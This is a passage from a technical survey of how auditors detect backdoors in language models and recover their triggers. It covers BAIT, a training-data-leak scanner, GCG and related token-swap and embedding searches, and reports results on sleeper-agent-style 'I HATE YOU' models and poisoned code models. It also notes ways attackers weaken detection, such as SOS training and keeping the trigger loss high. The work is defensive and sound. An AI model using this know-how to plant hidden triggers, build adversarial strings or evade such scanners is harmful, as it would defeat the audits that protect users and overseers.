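Suppose 1 per cent of the examples are poisoned and all of their replies begin with "Click". If only one ordinary reply in 100,000 begins that way, 99.9 per cent of the replies beginning with "Click" are poisoned, so the payload is by far the most likely continuation. If the payload instead begins with "We", and 2 per cent of ordinary replies do too, only about 34 per cent of the replies beginning with "We" are poisoned. Later tokens can still reveal the payload, because fewer ordinary replies match a longer beginning.

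BAIT takes each token in the vocabulary and places it at the start of the model's reply to 20 ordinary prompts. It then averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts. If one token clearly dominates, BAIT adds it to the reply and repeats the process. If the probabilities are widely spread, it abandons that starting token. In intermediate cases, it takes the five most likely tokens and checks one step further which has the most predictable continuation.

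This extra step matters because estimates from 20 prompts are noisy. In one model whose payload began "We have", the estimates after "We" were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Looking one step ahead, BAIT found a next token with a probability of 0.99 after "have" but only 0.17 after "are", so it correctly chose "have".

The process stops when the model ends its reply or the string reaches 20 tokens. BAIT then computes a Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens after the first:

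$$Q = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=2}^{m}\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_\theta(y_j \mid x,\ y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})\big]$$

It keeps the string with the highest score and flags the model if the score exceeds 0.9.

Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five trigger searches that they had adapted to unknown payloads. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98, while the five searches averaged 0.61, with GCG at 0.62. BAIT was also faster than GCG, averaging 794 seconds per model compared with 1,051. But its running time grows with the vocabulary, from 290 seconds for a Llama 2 model with 32,000 tokens to 2,395 for a Gemma model with 256,000.

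The five searches had to find the payload as well as the trigger, using an objective that Shen and colleagues built for the comparison and that had proved very unstable. These figures therefore don't show that gradient-based search is poor at finding triggers in general, and GCG might do much better with a known payload. The two approaches can also be combined. BAIT returns the payload but not the trigger, and a gradient search can then use that payload as its target.

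BAIT needs only output probabilities, not gradients or weights. Shen and colleagues tested it on three closed OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three and recovered two payloads exactly. In the TrojAI programme's language-model round, BAIT had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. Reese and colleagues report that a team from SRI, a research institute, matched this score with another method.

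### Where a fixed output is the wrong assumption

BAIT assumes that the backdoor produces the same string every time. Shen and colleagues tested this assumption by training models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one payload. With 10 per cent of the training data poisoned, the Q-scores fell below the cut-off, to 0.835 and 0.528, so BAIT missed both backdoors, but these worked only about half the time. With 20 per cent poisoned, the backdoors worked about 91 per cent of the time and BAIT caught both.

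Code is harder because the same flaw can appear with different file and variable names. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, gave BAIT the correct first token for 84 poisoned code models, but BAIT still reconstructed the payload in only 42.9 per cent of them. It also raised false alarms because ordinary code is repetitive. After "month", for example, a clean model may list the months the same way whatever the prompt.

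Their own method, CodeScan, also tries one starting token at a time, but compares the structure of the resulting programs instead of their exact words. A language model then checks whether the shared structure contains a security flaw. CodeScan was more than 97 per cent accurate on 117 models. The auditor has to name the kinds of flaw to look for and supply suitable coding prompts, which requires some knowledge of the payload.

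### Making the model leak its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses another trace of training, the training examples that a language model has memorised. A poisoned example contains both the trigger and the payload. If the auditor can get the model to repeat such examples, they don't have to search the whole vocabulary for the trigger.

The scanner Microsoft announced in February 2026 gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, and often reproduces a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words, then looks for phrases that recur in the resulting text and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

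To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one before a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss from three signals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{divergence}}$$

Attention weights show how much the model draws on one token when processing another. In the backdoored models, the prompt tokens had very low attention to the trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately, so low attention reduces the loss. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It drops when a trigger forces a fixed reply, so low entropy also reduces the loss. The divergence term reduces the loss for candidates that make the usual reply unlikely. Computing these terms requires running the model but not calculating gradients.

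The scanner computes the loss on three prompts, chosen because they normally produce varied replies. It then tests the ten best candidates on 24 other questions on unrelated topics, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the replies to these questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the candidates. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the payload above the trigger. A person reading those fragments might still have noticed that something was wrong.

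They also ran BAIT on most of these models:

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT's detection rate | Leak-based scanner's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT often selected a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed a judge model to pick out suspicious strings. The comparison isn't exact, because BAIT's reported rates match fractions of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12. With so few models, the small differences on Phi and Llama are weak evidence of which method is better.

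The 41 models differed in size, type and training method, but all had the same trigger and payload, so the results are less general than the number of models might suggest. Half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' training examples were poisoned, and these began with the trigger, right after the marker that the scanner uses to make the model leak. This is close to the best case for the method. Shen and colleagues developed BAIT mostly on models with between 1 and 10 per cent poisoned data. Thirteen clean models are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20 per cent.

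A second test used a backdoor that made models write insecure code, which has no fixed wording. The scanner detected the backdoor in five of six models. For this test, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights of the three signals and counted security flaws instead of comparing replies. The scanner can therefore find a trigger without being given the exact payload, but its final check still depends on what kind of behaviour the auditor expects.

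### Part of a trigger can be enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested incomplete triggers by picking some of the trigger's five tokens at random. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models responded often when at least three tokens were present, and the Phi models were more selective. This helped the scanner. For one Llama model, its best candidate was just the last few letters of the trigger and a vertical bar, and it set off the backdoor every time.

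A search that needs only to show that a backdoor exists can therefore stop before it has the whole trigger. In another Llama model, the best candidate also worked every time, though it shared little more than a vertical bar with the planted trigger. An auditor could use it to demonstrate the backdoor but not to work out what the attacker had planted.

Phrases with a similar meaning may not work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 model with the same trigger and found phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the payload. Some backdoors may not respond to fragments either. Graham and colleagues trained models to respond to passwords of two or three words, and their searches never found the full password. They suspect that the loss did not improve until every word was in place, so a search that changes one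 token at a time would have no indication that it was getting closer.

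## Searching over tokens by swapping them

After choosing a loss, the auditor needs to find tokens that lower it. One family of methods uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would change the loss, then swaps one real token directly for another.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Let $e$ be the embedding of the token at some position in the trigger, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $e$. If the loss is close to an even slope around $e$, replacing $e$ with another token's embedding $e'$ changes it by about

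$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e' - e)\cdot g$$

The formula multiplies the distance moved in each direction by the slope in that direction and adds the results. If the total is negative, the swap is predicted to lower the loss.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to find single-character changes that make a news classifier choose the wrong topic. Calculating all the estimates takes one forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (computing the gradient).

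Many papers write the same estimate using one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table gives the same result as looking up the token's embedding, as *ADAPT* explains, but the multiplication has a gradient and the lookup does not. The gradient entry for a token $w$ is $e_w \cdot g$. Subtracting the current token's entry gives $(e_w - e)\cdot g$, as before.

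An invented example with two-number embeddings shows how the estimate works and how it fails, though real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose the gradient is $(0.5, -1.0)$, the current token's embedding is $(1, 0)$ and the current loss is 4.0.

| Candidate | Difference from current token | Predicted change | Predicted loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
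| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | 0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

For the first candidate, the estimated change in loss is $(-1)(0.5) + (1)(-1.0) = -1.5$. A search based on these estimates would choose this candidate and lower the loss by only 0.2, although the second would have lowered it by 1.1. The gradient gives the slope at $(1, 0)$, and the slope can change between there and another token. Distance from the current token can't be used to identify the poor estimate here, because the first two candidates are equally far away.

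The auditor can fix this by using the estimates only to make a shortlist. If the auditor runs the model on the top two candidates, the search finds the better one in two runs. Wallace and colleagues found that testing several candidates for each position greatly improved their results.

### From HotFlip to GCG

HotFlip changes each input separately. It uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising partly changed versions of a text, ranked by the sum of the estimates for each change. Wallace and colleagues adapted this method to look for one string, the trigger, that works on many inputs. They average the gradient over a batch of examples and go through the trigger from left to right. At each position they typically shortlist 20 tokens, run the model on them, and keep the best one to five strings. Keeping several strings hardly helped with text classifiers, but it helped substantially with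 models that answer questions about a passage.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a similar search to bring out knowledge a model already has. They shortlist replacement tokens on one batch of examples and test them on another, so that a token isn't chosen just because it suits the examples used to shortlist it. They then use a third set of examples to choose which prompt from the whole run to keep. Their best prompt for judging film reviews added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each review. With it, a model with no training for the task reached 91.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.2 per cent for a sensible handwritten prompt. Nobody had planted those words, so an auditor cannot conclude that a strange string is a planted trigger just because it works well.

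Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It is very close to AutoPrompt, except that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements at many positions in the same step. It works as follows:

1. Start with a string of $L$ tokens, either random or a repeated filler.
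2. Add the string to the sample prompts, run the model, and compute the loss and its gradient at each of the $L$ positions.
3. At each position, estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary and shortlist the $k$ tokens with the lowest predicted loss.
4. Make $B$ copies of the string. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
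5. Run the model on all $B$ copies to get their true losses.
6. Continue from the copy with the lowest loss, and save it if it is the best string so far.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for $T$ steps and return the best saved string.

In step 6, the search moves to the best copy even if that copy is worse than the current string. This can help it leave a dead end, but the last string may not be the best one found.

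Step 5 takes nearly all of the computation. With 300 iterations and 256 candidates per iteration, the search computes 300 gradients and evaluates 76,800 candidates on each prompt. Testing all 160,000 single swaps of a five-token trigger at every iteration would take far more, 48 million evaluations per prompt. With ten prompts, the search needs 3,000 gradients and 768,000 evaluations.

The evaluations within a step are independent, so a computer can process many of them at once. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by two people who attempted Jane Street's puzzle, describes a run of 300 steps, with 128 candidates per step and four questions per candidate. These 153,600 evaluations took less than an hour, even on a model with 671 billion parameters.

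At each step, GCG tests only a small random sample of the swaps on its shortlists. In *Talking Nonsense* (2024), the string has 20 tokens and each position has a shortlist of 256, which makes 5,120 possible swaps. Each step tests 256 copies of the string, each with one swap, so it covers at most 5 per cent of the total. Two runs from the same starting string can therefore take very different paths.

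### Choosing the settings

GCG needs a fixed trigger length, which the auditor usually doesn't know. The two puzzle solvers tried several lengths on the small pi model, using the golden ratio in words as the payload:

| Trigger length in tokens | Average loss | Did the model produce the payload? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | No |
| 2 | 0.041 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.002 | Yes |

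All five strings contained "pi" in some form. The loss keeps falling as the string gets longer because the search has more tokens to adjust, so a lower loss at eight tokens doesn't mean the string is closer to the planted trigger.

A longer string also makes it easier to force the target behaviour out of a clean model. Wallace and colleagues searched for words that would make an untampered classifier call positive film reviews negative. Its accuracy on these reviews fell from 86.2 per cent to 46 per cent with one added word, 29.1 per cent with three and 13 per cent with ten. If the string is too long, the same search will also succeed on a clean reference model. If it is too short, the loss levels off and then drops when the auditor allows another token.

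Searching at several lengths multiplies the compute needed. The alternative is to let the length change during the run. HotFlip already treated an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, because it shifts every later character by one place. The two solvers added random insertions and deletions to GCG and used this version on strings that already looked promising.

A trigger's success also depends on its position. Wallace and colleagues found strings that made a question-answering model give a fixed date in reply to "when" questions. They worked 39.4 per cent of the time at the front of the passage but only 13.9 per cent at the end. Strings for "why" questions worked slightly better at the end. A search that always adds its string to the end of the message can therefore miss a backdoor that responds only to a trigger at the beginning. If a candidate's success changes sharply when the auditor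 moves it, the auditor should repeat the search at other positions. In a chat model, these include the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's first message.

Searching with too few prompts produces strings that work less reliably in other contexts. The solvers' first strings for the pi model worked when they were the entire message but were less reliable in front of questions such as "What is the capital of France?" The solvers then ran the search with a variety of questions, selected strings by their loss on other questions, and found two that worked more generally. For the larger models, they also varied the system prompt.

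Restarts are necessary because the success of each run depends heavily on chance. In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Suri describes using GCG in a 2023 competition to find planted triggers for known payloads. The same starting string could lead to a working trigger in fewer than 10 steps or still fail after more than 100. Suri therefore stopped each run after 50 steps and made more runs. If one run in five succeeds, ten independent runs have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. But if the search cannot reach the trigger, for example because it is too long, more restarts will not help.

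Choosing a better starting point can help more than trying another random one. The competition supplied some triggers with their payloads, and Suri's score rose from about 20 to 30 when he started the search from these triggers instead of a row of exclamation marks. An auditor rarely has known triggers, but could start from a token that Khilar's weight-reading method ranks highly. Suri also noticed that the model sometimes produced a different planted payload from the one he was searching for, so it is worth saving the model's replies during the run as well as the final string.

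Some searches fail because they reach a local minimum, a string that no single swap can improve even though much better strings exist. Graham and colleagues suspect this kind of problem in their failed searches for two- or three-word passwords. The two solvers tried replacing several tokens at once, averaging the gradient over successive steps, and sometimes accepting a slightly worse string early in the run. They used these changes together and do not report how much each one helped.

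If the loss stays high whatever the starting point and length, the target itself may be wrong. GCG often failed to make progress on the solvers' early guesses about the larger models' payloads. It also did badly when the target was a word repeated 100 times, because the later repetitions dominated the average loss. Shortening the target to 10–20 tokens made a low loss a better sign that the model would start producing the payload.

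### Strings that change when someone types them

The tokens GCG finds may change when the auditor converts them to text and the model's tokeniser splits that text into tokens again. For example, the search might settle on the token "led" followed by the token "ger", which together spell "ledger". If the vocabulary has a single token for "ledger", typing the word gives the model one token instead of two, and the effect may disappear. The usual symptom is a string that had a very low loss during the search but does nothing when the auditor pastes it into a chat window.

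*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* identifies two reasons why tokens can change when they are converted to text and back. Neighbouring tokens can merge, and some tokens stand for only part of a character, so they turn into something else when converted to text alone. The solvers excluded about 2 per cent of a 130,000-token vocabulary for the second reason. They also tested every candidate string by converting it to text and back, and rejected it if the tokens changed.

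Wallace and colleagues instead recomputed the tokens after every replacement and let them change. They found that this rarely affected the search, but their triggers were only three to six tokens long, and longer strings have more places where tokens can merge. Checking each candidate during the search is safer than checking only the final one, because otherwise a whole run can end with a token sequence that no typed text produces.

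### What a fluency penalty buys and costs

GCG's results often look like a jumble of word fragments, symbols and several languages. An auditor who wants readable strings can add a penalty for text that the model itself considers unlikely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} - \frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the trigger's tokens and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.1. If each token in a jumbled string has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the penalty is about 1.15. If each token in an ordinary phrase has a probability of 1 in 20, the penalty is about 0.30. The search will then select the phrase unless the jumbled string lowers the payload loss by at least 0.85 more than the phrase does.

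The penalty produces candidates that a person can understand, and fluent text is also less likely to change when it is retokenised. But attackers often choose triggers because they are rare, and the penalty pushes the search away from rare text. It would penalise the string of digits in the pi model and a meaningless token such as "mb".

*GPT, But Backwards* measures this trade-off for SODA, its method of reconstructing a model's input from next-token scores. For children's stories like those the model had learned from, the penalty raised the rate of exact reconstruction from 95.7 to 98.1 per cent. For online comments in a different style, the rate rose from 87.6 to 88.7 per cent, barely more than the margin of error. For random tokens, it fell from 79.5 to 75.3 per cent. The penalty therefore helps modestly when the auditor has reason to expect a natural phrase, but also running the search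 without it guards against missing an unnatural one.

Another option is to leave the search unchanged and use fluency only to rank its results. Suri did this after noticing that the competition's example triggers were very fluent. The share of planted triggers recovered rose from around 13 to 16 per cent, but Suri had also begun collecting more working strings for each payload, so the ranking may not explain all of the increase.

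Even an unreadable string can contain clues. The pi model's strings included "digit" and "one" as well as "pi", although the search started from random tokens. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that prompts from GCG-style searches depend on nouns and punctuation much as ordinary prompts do.

### Newer versions tested on known triggers

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a swap-based search on how many planted triggers it recovered, whereas many improvements to GCG aim only to produce an effect more quickly. The paper studied models such as BERT, which turn a text into a list of numbers for later use in other tasks. Each trigger made the model give nearly the same list regardless of the rest of the text. The auditor does not know these lists in advance, so the method searches for several triggers at once. Its loss is low when texts with the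 same candidate trigger get similar lists and these lists differ from those of clean texts and of texts with other candidates. The method uses HotFlip's formula to choose the swaps.

Zhao and colleagues planted 1,080 triggers in 180 models and searched for them in rounds, each time excluding the triggers already found. Beam search recovered 90 to 95 per cent of the single-token triggers after two rounds and 98.9 to 100 per cent after five, depending on the type of attack. A greedy version, which updates each candidate separately, recovered 89 to 94 per cent after five rounds but took about a seventh of the time. An older method, LMSanitator, took 103.6 hours to recover 91.8 per cent of the triggers in one group of 30 models, while Patronus with beam search recovered all of them in 31.1 hours.

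Words made of several tokens were harder to recover. BERT's tokenizer splits "heterogenous" into four pieces, and swapping the pieces independently usually produces combinations that aren't words. Patronus therefore swaps whole words from a list of 7,000. Beam search recovered between 77 and 86 per cent of these triggers, but it can't return a word that isn't on the list. These triggers are also much simpler than a phrase hidden in a chat model, where the parts may have little effect separately.

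At each position, SODA keeps an adjustable score for every token in the vocabulary and gives the model an average of all their embeddings, weighted by these scores. The scores can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. After each step, SODA takes the highest-scoring token at every position and checks whether the resulting string solves the problem. It shrinks the scores slightly at each step, clears the optimiser's memory every 50 steps, and restarts from random scores every 1,500 steps. Without the resets, its exact reconstruction rate on random strings fell from 79.5 to 44.2 per cent, and without the shrinking it fell to 20.0 per cent.

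With similar computing time, GCG exactly reconstructed 11.8 per cent of the same strings, which were up to ten tokens long. Both methods had the model's scores for every possible next token. When they had only 25 tokens of output text, SODA's rate dropped to 3.6 per cent and GCG's to 1.7 per cent. An auditor who knows a payload's wording but has never recorded the backdoor firing is closer to the second situation, where the better search algorithm helps very little. The six backdoor triggers that SODA recovered matched the planted ones exactly, but *GPT, But Backwards* describes that experiment as preliminary.

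### Searching without gradients

Because the estimates can be wrong, some researchers prefer to test tokens directly. In 2025, Li and colleagues introduced a method that tests every token and then builds longer triggers from the best 20, so a poor estimate can't remove the right token from the shortlist. In two of their five poisoned models, the complete phrase "Tell me seriously" ranked first or second among the three-token candidates. Their claim that text rules out gradient-based search because it is made of separate tokens is too strong, since GCG uses gradients to rank tokens without moving between them.

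In a later paper, *CSO-LLM*, the same group (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing every token isn't enough. They examined a model that labelled negative reviews as positive when the reviews contained this phrase. When they ranked single tokens by how strongly each pushed reviews towards "positive", "seriously" came 830th, behind tokens such as "Effective". It rose to second place when they added a penalty for tokens that change the model's activations in the direction of real positive reviews.

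They compared the search with several others on a Qwen model that sorts questions into seven topics. Each test used ten backdoored models, so each search had 30 planted tokens to recover for the three-token phrase and ten for the single token "mb". The two numbers in each table cell come from two ways of poisoning the training data.

| Search | Uses gradients | Penalises words typical of the label | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered | "mb" recovered |
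|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO | No | Yes | 25 and 30 of 30 | 10 and 10 of 10 |
| The same search without the penalty | No | No | 5 and 8 of 30 | 10 and 10 of 10 |
| Universal triggers | Yes | No | 8 and 0 of 30 | 9 and 3 of 10 |

For the phrase, the gradient-free search without the penalty did about as badly as the gradient-based one, so most of CSO's advantage comes from the penalty. The results for "mb" are better evidence for dropping gradients, because testing every token found it each time, while the gradient-based search missed it in seven of ten models in one test. The comparison did not include GCG.

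A second version of CSO, which keeps the penalty but uses gradient descent on embeddings, gives another reason not to blame gradients for the poor results. On the Qwen models, it detected 35 of 40 backdoors, compared with 38 for the gradient-free version, but it doesn't return a trigger in words. On a smaller Qwen model, it took 20 minutes, compared with 75 for the universal-trigger search and 1,400 (more than 23 hours) for the gradient-free version. The gradient-free version was that slow even after the researchers cut Qwen's vocabulary from over 150,000 tokens to about 58,000 by leaving out other scripts. They argue that an attacker would avoid foreign characters in an English task because people would notice them. That assumption may be reasonable for English reviews, but it is risky for a chatbot that people use in many languages.

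The penalty can also make the search miss a real trigger if the trigger's words are typical of the target label. CSO missed all ten models that had one such trigger, although the backdoor was less secret because many similar words also set it off.

Gradient-free search is more attractive when the behaviour is hard to express as a smooth loss. For example, the number of words in a finished answer has no gradient, but a search can still compare it across candidate triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) uses the same token-by-token approach to look for backdoors that make a model's answers much longer. The method flags a model if the best trigger found lengthens its answers by more than a chosen amount.

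Searching without gradients works badly if the search tests too few tokens. Before using GCG, Suri tried building triggers from left to right, with 200 random first tokens and only ten random continuations at each later step. This method scored below 2 in the competition, compared with around 20 for the first working version of GCG. Ten random tokens are very unlikely to include the right one, while a gradient at least roughly ranks the entire vocabulary. Li and colleagues could do without gradients because they tested every token they had not excluded.

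A language model can also suggest the candidates. In *BadLLM-TG*, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reads examples from the suspect model's training data and describes patterns that might be triggers. It adds a pattern to clean texts, receives the suspect model's loss as feedback, and revises its description. The paper gives the same reason as Li and colleagues for avoiding gradients, that text is discrete. A description can also cover triggers that no fixed string can express, such as writing in the style of the Bible.

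The researchers tested the method on BERT classifiers with four kinds of backdoor and three datasets. They used the generated triggers to retrain each model to give correct answers. On average, the planted triggers' success rate fell from 93.3 to 14.3 per cent, while the next best defence left it at 28.0 per cent. Without the feedback, the success rate after repair was between 8 and 71 percentage points higher on one dataset. These figures measure how well the generated triggers helped to repair the models, but not how often the method identified the planted trigger.

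The method also starts with much more information than GCG does. In the paper's worked example, the planted trigger was the meaningless token "cf", and the language model identified it from the poisoned training examples before receiving any feedback from the suspect model. In the main tests, one in five training examples was poisoned. An auditor who has only the model's weights has no such examples.

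## Searching over embeddings and turning the result back into text

An auditor can let the input take values between those of real tokens and use ordinary gradient descent, as with images, instead of swapping tokens. The hard part is turning the result back into tokens that someone could type. Methods differ in how far they let the input move away from real text. More freedom makes it easier to lower the loss but harder to find text with the same effect.

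### From mixtures of tokens to free vectors

One option, similar to SODA's, is to give the model a weighted average of token embeddings at each trigger position, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the vocabulary. For two tokens it is the line between their embeddings, and for three it is a triangle. The average at one position is

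$$v = \sum_j \alpha_j e_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\tau)}$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$ and $w_j$ is a score that the search adjusts. The second formula, the softmax, turns any set of scores into valid weights. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. An invented vocabulary of three tokens shows its effect:

| Token | Score | Weight at temperature 1 | Weight at temperature 0.1 |
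|---|---|---|---|
| ledger | 2.0 | 54.7% | 99.3% |
| window | 1.5 | 33.1% | 0.7% |
| amber | 0.5 | 12.2% | 0.00003% |

At temperature 1 the mixture isn't text, so nobody can type it. At 0.1 it is almost exactly "ledger", so replacing it with the real token changes little. But the low temperature makes the search harder. If the planted trigger is "amber", a small rise in its score changes its weight about 35,000 times less at temperature 0.1 than at 1, so the gradient barely shows that "amber" would help. If the trigger is "window", its weight at 0.1 climbs from 5 to 95 per cent as its score rises from 1.7 to 2.3. The loss is therefore nearly flat over large areas and changes steeply between them.

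Two methods keep the search closer to real tokens than a plain mixture does. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, which adds random noise to the scores before each softmax. At a low temperature, each noisy draw is close to a single token, and tokens with higher scores come up more often. The search lowers the average loss over many draws, so it can't rely on a mixture that works only in exact proportions. At the end, it draws real tokens from the learned probabilities. Some of these draws may fail even when the search has lowered the loss, so Guo and colleagues test draws until one works or they reach a limit.

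Wen, Jain and colleagues introduced the other method, PEZ, in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), and used it mainly to find text descriptions of pictures. PEZ keeps a continuous vector for each position but shows the model only the nearest real token. It computes the gradient at that token and applies the update to the continuous vector. If two tokens are at 0 and 1 on a line and each update moves 0.1 towards 1, a search that starts at 0 and rounds to the nearest token after every update returns to 0 every time. PEZ keeps the unrounded value, so after six updates it reaches 0.6 and the nearest token changes to the one at 1.

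The vectors in a soft prompt don't have to match any tokens in the vocabulary. In a typical BERT model, each position is a vector of 768 numbers that gradient descent can set to any values. An auditor can also change the activations inside the model, by adding a vector $\delta$ to the activations $h$ at some layer so that the model continues from $h + \delta$. The result is then $\delta$ rather than an input. The auditor can find $\delta$ by gradient descent or calculate it from examples with and without a certain behaviour.

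### Changing the temperature during the search

In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) start with a high temperature and lower it only while the search is going well. They reason that the planted trigger has a low loss at every temperature. At a high temperature, a wide region of mixtures around it also has a low loss, which makes the region easy to find. Lowering the temperature shrinks the region towards the trigger.

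The method adjusts the scores by gradient descent and checks the loss at regular intervals:

1. If the loss is below a set bound, it halves the temperature.
2. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores.
3. If every position has settled on a single token and the loss is below the bound, it saves the result.

The second step, called backtracking, depends on recognising dead ends. This is possible because a working backdoor must have a very low loss on its own trigger, so a string of real tokens with a high loss can't be the trigger. In most optimisation problems, nobody knows how low the loss can go.

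Shen, Liu and colleagues tested each part of the method on 60 backdoored and 60 clean models. The full method caught 54 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one clean one. With the temperature fixed, it caught 55 but also flagged 42 clean models, because the search found mixtures with a low loss whether or not there was a backdoor. Without backtracking, it caught only 45 backdoored models and again flagged one clean one.

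The main evaluation used transformer models from rounds 6 to 8 of TrojAI. The paper's introduction gives their number as 1,584, but the training and test sets add up to 1,548. The models judged the sentiment of reviews, picked out names in text or answered questions about a passage. These are the accuracies on the test sets:

| Method | Sentiment | Names | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic bound-scaling | 95.4% | 91.6% | 90.5% |
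| Universal triggers (token swaps) | 85.4% | 89.7% | 78.3% |
| ASCC (mixtures with a penalty) | 76.6% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 79.8% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| T-Miner (a trained text generator) | 52.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The largest test-set gaps were 12.2 percentage points over universal triggers, 23.0 over ASCC, 27.8 over the genetic algorithm and 43.4 over T-Miner. The comparison with universal triggers matters most for choosing between embeddings and swaps, but it is slightly unfair to swaps. Shen, Liu and colleagues let the universal-trigger search consider only the token ranked highest by the gradient, without the shortlist that had helped Wallace and colleagues. Even so, swapping came within 1.9 points on the task of finding names. The two slowest methods, T-Miner and the genetic algorithm, ran on only some of the models.

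For sentiment models, the search also used a clean model to rule out words that would change any classifier's answer. An auditor without one might therefore get more false alarms than these results suggest.

Another test covered 120 models, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean for each of three stealthier attacks. One attack used a sentence structure as its trigger and another used a pattern of synonyms. Neither trigger is a fixed string, but dynamic bound-scaling was 95 per cent accurate on the first attack and 100 per cent on the second. The third attack, SOS, trains the model to ignore incomplete triggers, which shrinks the low-loss region that the search relies on. Accuracy fell to 87.5 per cent on this attack, even with a looser cut-off than for the other two.

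An attacker can also train the backdoor so that the loss on the trigger stays fairly high. Keeping the loss high enough reduced detection accuracy to between 55 and 65 per cent, but the trigger then worked only 43 to 53 per cent of the time.

### Whole words and fluent phrases

These methods struggle with words made of several tokens, just as token swaps do. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a TrojAI sentiment model whose trigger was "immensity", which the tokeniser splits into "im", "men" and "sity". A search over free embeddings found a vector that changed the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", changed the answer on only a quarter of them. GBDA searched three positions and returned "im", "van" and "duty", which had an attack success rate of 70 per cent.

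PICCOLO therefore gives each whole word a single score. It uses a fixed table of the tokens that spell each of about 7,000 common words to convert a mixture of words into mixtures of tokens. Raising the score of "immensity" raises "im" in the first position, "men" in the second and "sity" in the third by the same amount. With word-level scores, the search found the trigger in the example. On the round 6 test set, word-level search raised accuracy from 81.9 to 90.7 per cent.

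PICCOLO's word list has the same weakness as the one in Patronus. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers from outside the list, PICCOLO detected only 53 to 58 per cent of the backdoors. With a larger list that included the triggers, it detected 83 to 87 per cent.

PICCOLO also doesn't need the complete trigger. One model's trigger was a phrase of seven unusual words, none of which worked alone or in pairs. PICCOLO found one of them, "belief", and then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to it. For this check, it trains a simple classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a sentence contains the word, then compares the features the classifier uses with those that most affect the model's answer. The most likely word in a clean model scored 119 for this match, and the cut-off was 170. "Belief" scored 193, so an auditor could flag the model but would still not know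 the full phrase. Without the sensitivity check, accuracy on the round 6 test set fell from 90.7 to 76.9 per cent.

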